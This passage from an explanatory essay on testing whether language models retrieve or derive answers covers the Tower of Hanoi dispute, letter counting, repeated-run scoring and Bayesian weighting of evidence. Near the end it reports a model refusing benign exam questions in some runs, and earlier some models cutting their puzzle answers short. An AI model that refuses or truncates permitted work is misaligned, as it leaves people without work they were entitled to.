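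An ambiguous question can also produce a predictable wrong answer. A question from another benchmark in the study asked for the energy of a magnetic system without saying which of two common spin conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. If the wrong answer an evaluator predicts is right under another convention, a model that gives it may only have read the question differently.

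The figure of 12 in 250 comes from one model, and on two of the benchmarks the model had up to five attempts at each question, which removed many occasional slips. The reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by an AI. When two reviewers judged the same answer, they disagreed 29% of the time, and a third decided. Nobody checked the answers that the graders had accepted, so the review would have missed any standard mistake that appeared in both the answer key and the model's answer.

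A few of the real errors do look like retrieval. In a separate set of runs, the model made four attempts at a problem about a quantity called the spectral action, and in three of them it used a minus sign from a paper that calculates something related but different. It had tools in those runs, so it may have looked the paper up instead of remembering it. On another problem, all four attempts correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves, which sum to 192. Physicists normally divide by these numbers, so the model may have answered the usual question instead of the one it was given.

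### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Errors in long tasks are hard to interpret, and the Apple study that reported a collapse in accuracy is a good example. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that can be made steadily longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

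Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. At around eight disks, accuracy fell to nearly zero for most of the models. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

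Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment was badly designed. In one of the other puzzles, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the models scored zero for failing to solve it. On the Tower of Hanoi, some models stopped partway, with a note that this was to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

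Lawsen is right about the river puzzle, and a later version of the Apple paper leaves out the impossible cases. But the models tested mostly failed with three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves. His argument about length is weaker, because by his own estimate a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for at least 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues also report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at about move 40, long before the answer reached the limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks.

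Some of the collapse is simple arithmetic. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it completes the whole puzzle with probability p raised to the number of moves. With p = 0.99:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

A model that uses the right method but gets one move in a hundred wrong would therefore seem to lose the ability to solve the puzzle between five and ten disks. A constant error rate doesn't fully explain Claude's results, though. An error about every 40 moves would make it fail the five-disk puzzle about half the time, and Claude hardly ever failed it, so its errors must have become more frequent as the puzzle grew.

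In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found sharp falls. They assume that real reasoning would decline gradually and that an abrupt fall points to pattern matching. But they also give the formula behind the table above, and under that formula a constant error rate is enough to produce an abrupt fall.

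Splitting a task into small steps helps a great deal. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) does this with the Tower of Hanoi, and it completed more than a million steps without a mistake. To find out what went wrong, an evaluator can copy the design of *LEAD* (2026), which puts the best strategy in the prompt and makes the model write both its move and the resulting position. The evaluator can then tell a wrong move from a right move that the model recorded wrongly.

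Neither side of the dispute tested for retrieval. An illegal move at step 40 doesn't show retrieval, because it doesn't match a published answer to a similar question. Programming textbooks have printed the Tower of Hanoi solution for decades, so the model could have recalled the program Lawsen cites rather than derived it.

Shojaee and colleagues make one argument about memory. Claude made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in the river puzzle, and they suggest that large river puzzles are rarer on the web, though they did not search any training text. Lawsen's explanation is that a simple rule determines each move in the Tower of Hanoi, while other puzzles require a search. Gemini's results fit his explanation better. Gemini solved the river puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where few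 sequences of moves work.

### Losing count

In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan tested execution with about the simplest task there is. They asked 126 model variants, with tools switched off, to count a row of identical letters. They varied the lengths at random around a target and raised the target as long as the average error stayed below 5%.

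The models counted accurately up to some length and then failed abruptly. Beyond that length, their answers were often far off and fell on round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. Reasoning versions used many more tokens than the standard ones but gained little, and some did worse. In one open model, Dai and Fan found a direction in the activations that tracked the count closely and disappeared at the length where the answers went wrong.

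They conclude that models only imitate rule-following, using a limited supply of internal states much as a child counts on fingers. The limit is real, but a person who loses count at 300 was still following the rule until then. The experiment measures how long a model can keep track without notes or tools, not whether it applied the right rule.

Dai and Fan's models had no published value to recall, but their wrong answers still clustered on round numbers. This is the most useful finding for anyone testing for retrieval, because it shows that wrong answers can cluster even when there is nothing to recall. A cluster is therefore evidence of retrieval only if it falls on the wrong answer that the evaluator predicted, and that answer should not be a round number that a model might give when it can't solve the problem.

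### Repeated runs and families of questions

A model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, because its tokens are sampled partly at random. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how much this matters on easy tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam above them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

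The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right. The exam's stricter score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that score.

A single wrong answer can affect the two scores very differently. Suppose a model answers three of the four questions in a family correctly in all six runs, and the fourth correctly in five of the six. It has 23 right answers out of 24, or 96%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four runs of the fourth question exclude the wrong answer, so the family scores 5/15, or 33%.

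If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did better because their failures were concentrated in a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed every time, and the other half from questions it failed only sometimes.

Occasional failure is poor evidence of retrieval. The weights are the same in every run, so any stored answer is always present, and misreading a picture or miscopying a result would also produce occasional failures. In 42 failures on simple text procedures, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different one.

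Failing every time doesn't prove retrieval either. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which had 78 wrong runs out of 108, while the other three questions together had 11. Models from three companies are unlikely to share a misleading memory about one variant of a newly written question, so that variant is probably harder in some way.

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause. It attributed 73% to errors in seeing the picture and only 8% to solving the familiar version of a changed puzzle or accepting a false premise. Most retrieval failures would belong in this second group. The percentages are approximate because Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the models tested and read only one wrong response for each model and question. The exam includes only questions that at least one model failed during the exam's design, so its failure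 rates don't apply to everyday use.

A few failures contained no answer. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its runs, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its family score from 63.0% to 67.4%. Claude Haiku 5.5 hit its output limit at least once in 14.7% of the families. An evaluator who marks such runs as wrong answers will mistake refusals and runs cut off by the output limit for faulty reasoning.

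### How much one answer is worth

Suppose a question has passed all these checks and the model gives the wrong answer that the evaluator predicted. Bayes' rule shows how far this should change the evaluator's mind. The percentages here are invented:

| Answer to the altered problem | If the model retrieves | If the model derives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted wrong answer | 80% | 5% | 16 to 1 for retrieval |
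| Some other wrong answer | 15% | 10% | 1.5 to 1 for retrieval |
| The correct answer | 5% | 85% | 17 to 1 for derivation |

We multiply the odds from before the test by the ratio to get the odds after it. If the evaluator began with odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% probability) that the model would retrieve its answer to this question, the predicted wrong answer raises them to 16 to 4 (80%). A different wrong answer raises the probability only to 27%, and a correct answer lowers it to about 1.4%.

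The result depends heavily on the 5%, which is how often a model that derives its answer would make the predicted mistake anyway. An evaluator can estimate this rate by restating the problem in unfamiliar terms, so that the model has little to recognise, and counting how often the same wrong answer appears.

A correct answer to a novel question needs the same treatment. The ratio of 17 to 1 assumes that nobody has published the answer. If there is a 10% chance that somebody has, and a model that retrieves would then give it 80% of the time, retrieval produces the correct answer with probability

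0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125

and the ratio falls to 0.85 ÷ 0.125 = 6.8. For the random-host version of the Monty Hall problem, which many introductions discuss, the chance of publication in the training text might be 60%. Retrieval then gives the right answer half the time, and the ratio is only 1.7. Checking for contamination can therefore do more for the verdict than asking more questions.

### Why similar questions do not multiply

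A single cause can make a model give the predicted wrong answer to ten variants of one problem, so the ten answers are not independent evidence. Multiplying together a factor of 16 for each answer gives odds of about a trillion to one, which is far too high.

Suppose a model that derives its answers has a 3% chance of misreading the new rule, in which case it gives the predicted wrong answer to all ten variants. If it reads the rule correctly, it gives that answer to each variant only 2% of the time. Its chance of giving the predicted answer to any one variant is still about 5%, but its chance of giving it to all ten is about 3%, nearly all of it from the misreading. Suppose also that a model that retrieves has an 80% chance of recognising the famous problem in all ten variants, and otherwise recognises it in none. The ten answers together then favour retrieval by 0.80 ÷ 0.03, or about 27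 to 1, compared with about 16 to 1 for the first answer alone, so the last nine add very little.

A single unnoticed publication, or a shortcut that happens to work, can also explain correct answers to every version of a problem, so three altered problems that rely on different premises give stronger evidence than thirty versions of one.

How closely related the questions are is something an evaluator can measure. In *Humanity's First Exam*, failures within a family had a correlation of 0.09 to 0.20 for the leading models, where 0 would mean that they were unrelated. A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that a set is worth:

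number of questions ÷ (1 + (family size − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.20, the exam's 544 questions are equivalent to 544 ÷ 1.6 = 340 independent questions. The correlation could be much higher in a test built on one famous problem. Repeated runs of a question add even less, since they measure only how consistently the model answers that question.

### From counts to a verdict

The safest approach is to count each family once. Suppose an evaluator has 30 families of altered probability problems, all based on originals that the model can solve, and records the model's most common answer for each family. In this example, which is also invented, 21 answers are correct, 6 match the predicted wrong answer, 2 are wrong in some other way and 1 is unfinished.

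If a model that derives its answers makes the predicted mistake 5% of the time, we would expect 1.5 such families in 30. The chance of six or more is about 0.3%, so slips are an unlikely explanation. The evaluator can conclude that this model, at this setting, sometimes retrieves its answers to altered probability problems. The best estimate of the retrieval rate is 6 in 30, or 20%, but with so few families the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 37%.

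The conclusion should also account for the 21 correct families. If the contamination checks found nothing, the model probably derived most of those answers, and saying that it "retrieves" would be as misleading as ignoring the six failures. The estimate also doesn't apply to law or chess, where the training texts are different and the model may be more or less likely to default to a familiar answer.

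### What a report should state

Other people can judge or repeat a test only if the report includes the following:

- The exact model version and the date of each run. Dai and Fan recorded both for the models they reached over the internet.
- The reasoning setting, with proof that the test program applied it. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a family score of 35.3% at low effort and 67.6% at maximum, while Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at both. An early version of *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 got only 7 of 11 questions right at low effort. A rerun that explicitly requested low effort gave 11 out of 11, and the researchers withdrew the claim, which they now put down to a probable fault in their test program.
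- The tools the model could use, including web search.
- The full prompts, including every variant, together with the answer key, the predicted wrong answers and the marking rules.
- The number of runs per question, how the evaluator combined them, and how many ended without an answer.
- A human baseline, with details of who took part and under what conditions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people got 90.8% of the original questions right, but the researchers had already removed questions that fewer than three of four people could solve. Before that, the figure was 80.3%. Each person also answered a question only once and saw none of the variants, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 16 correct answers in a row.
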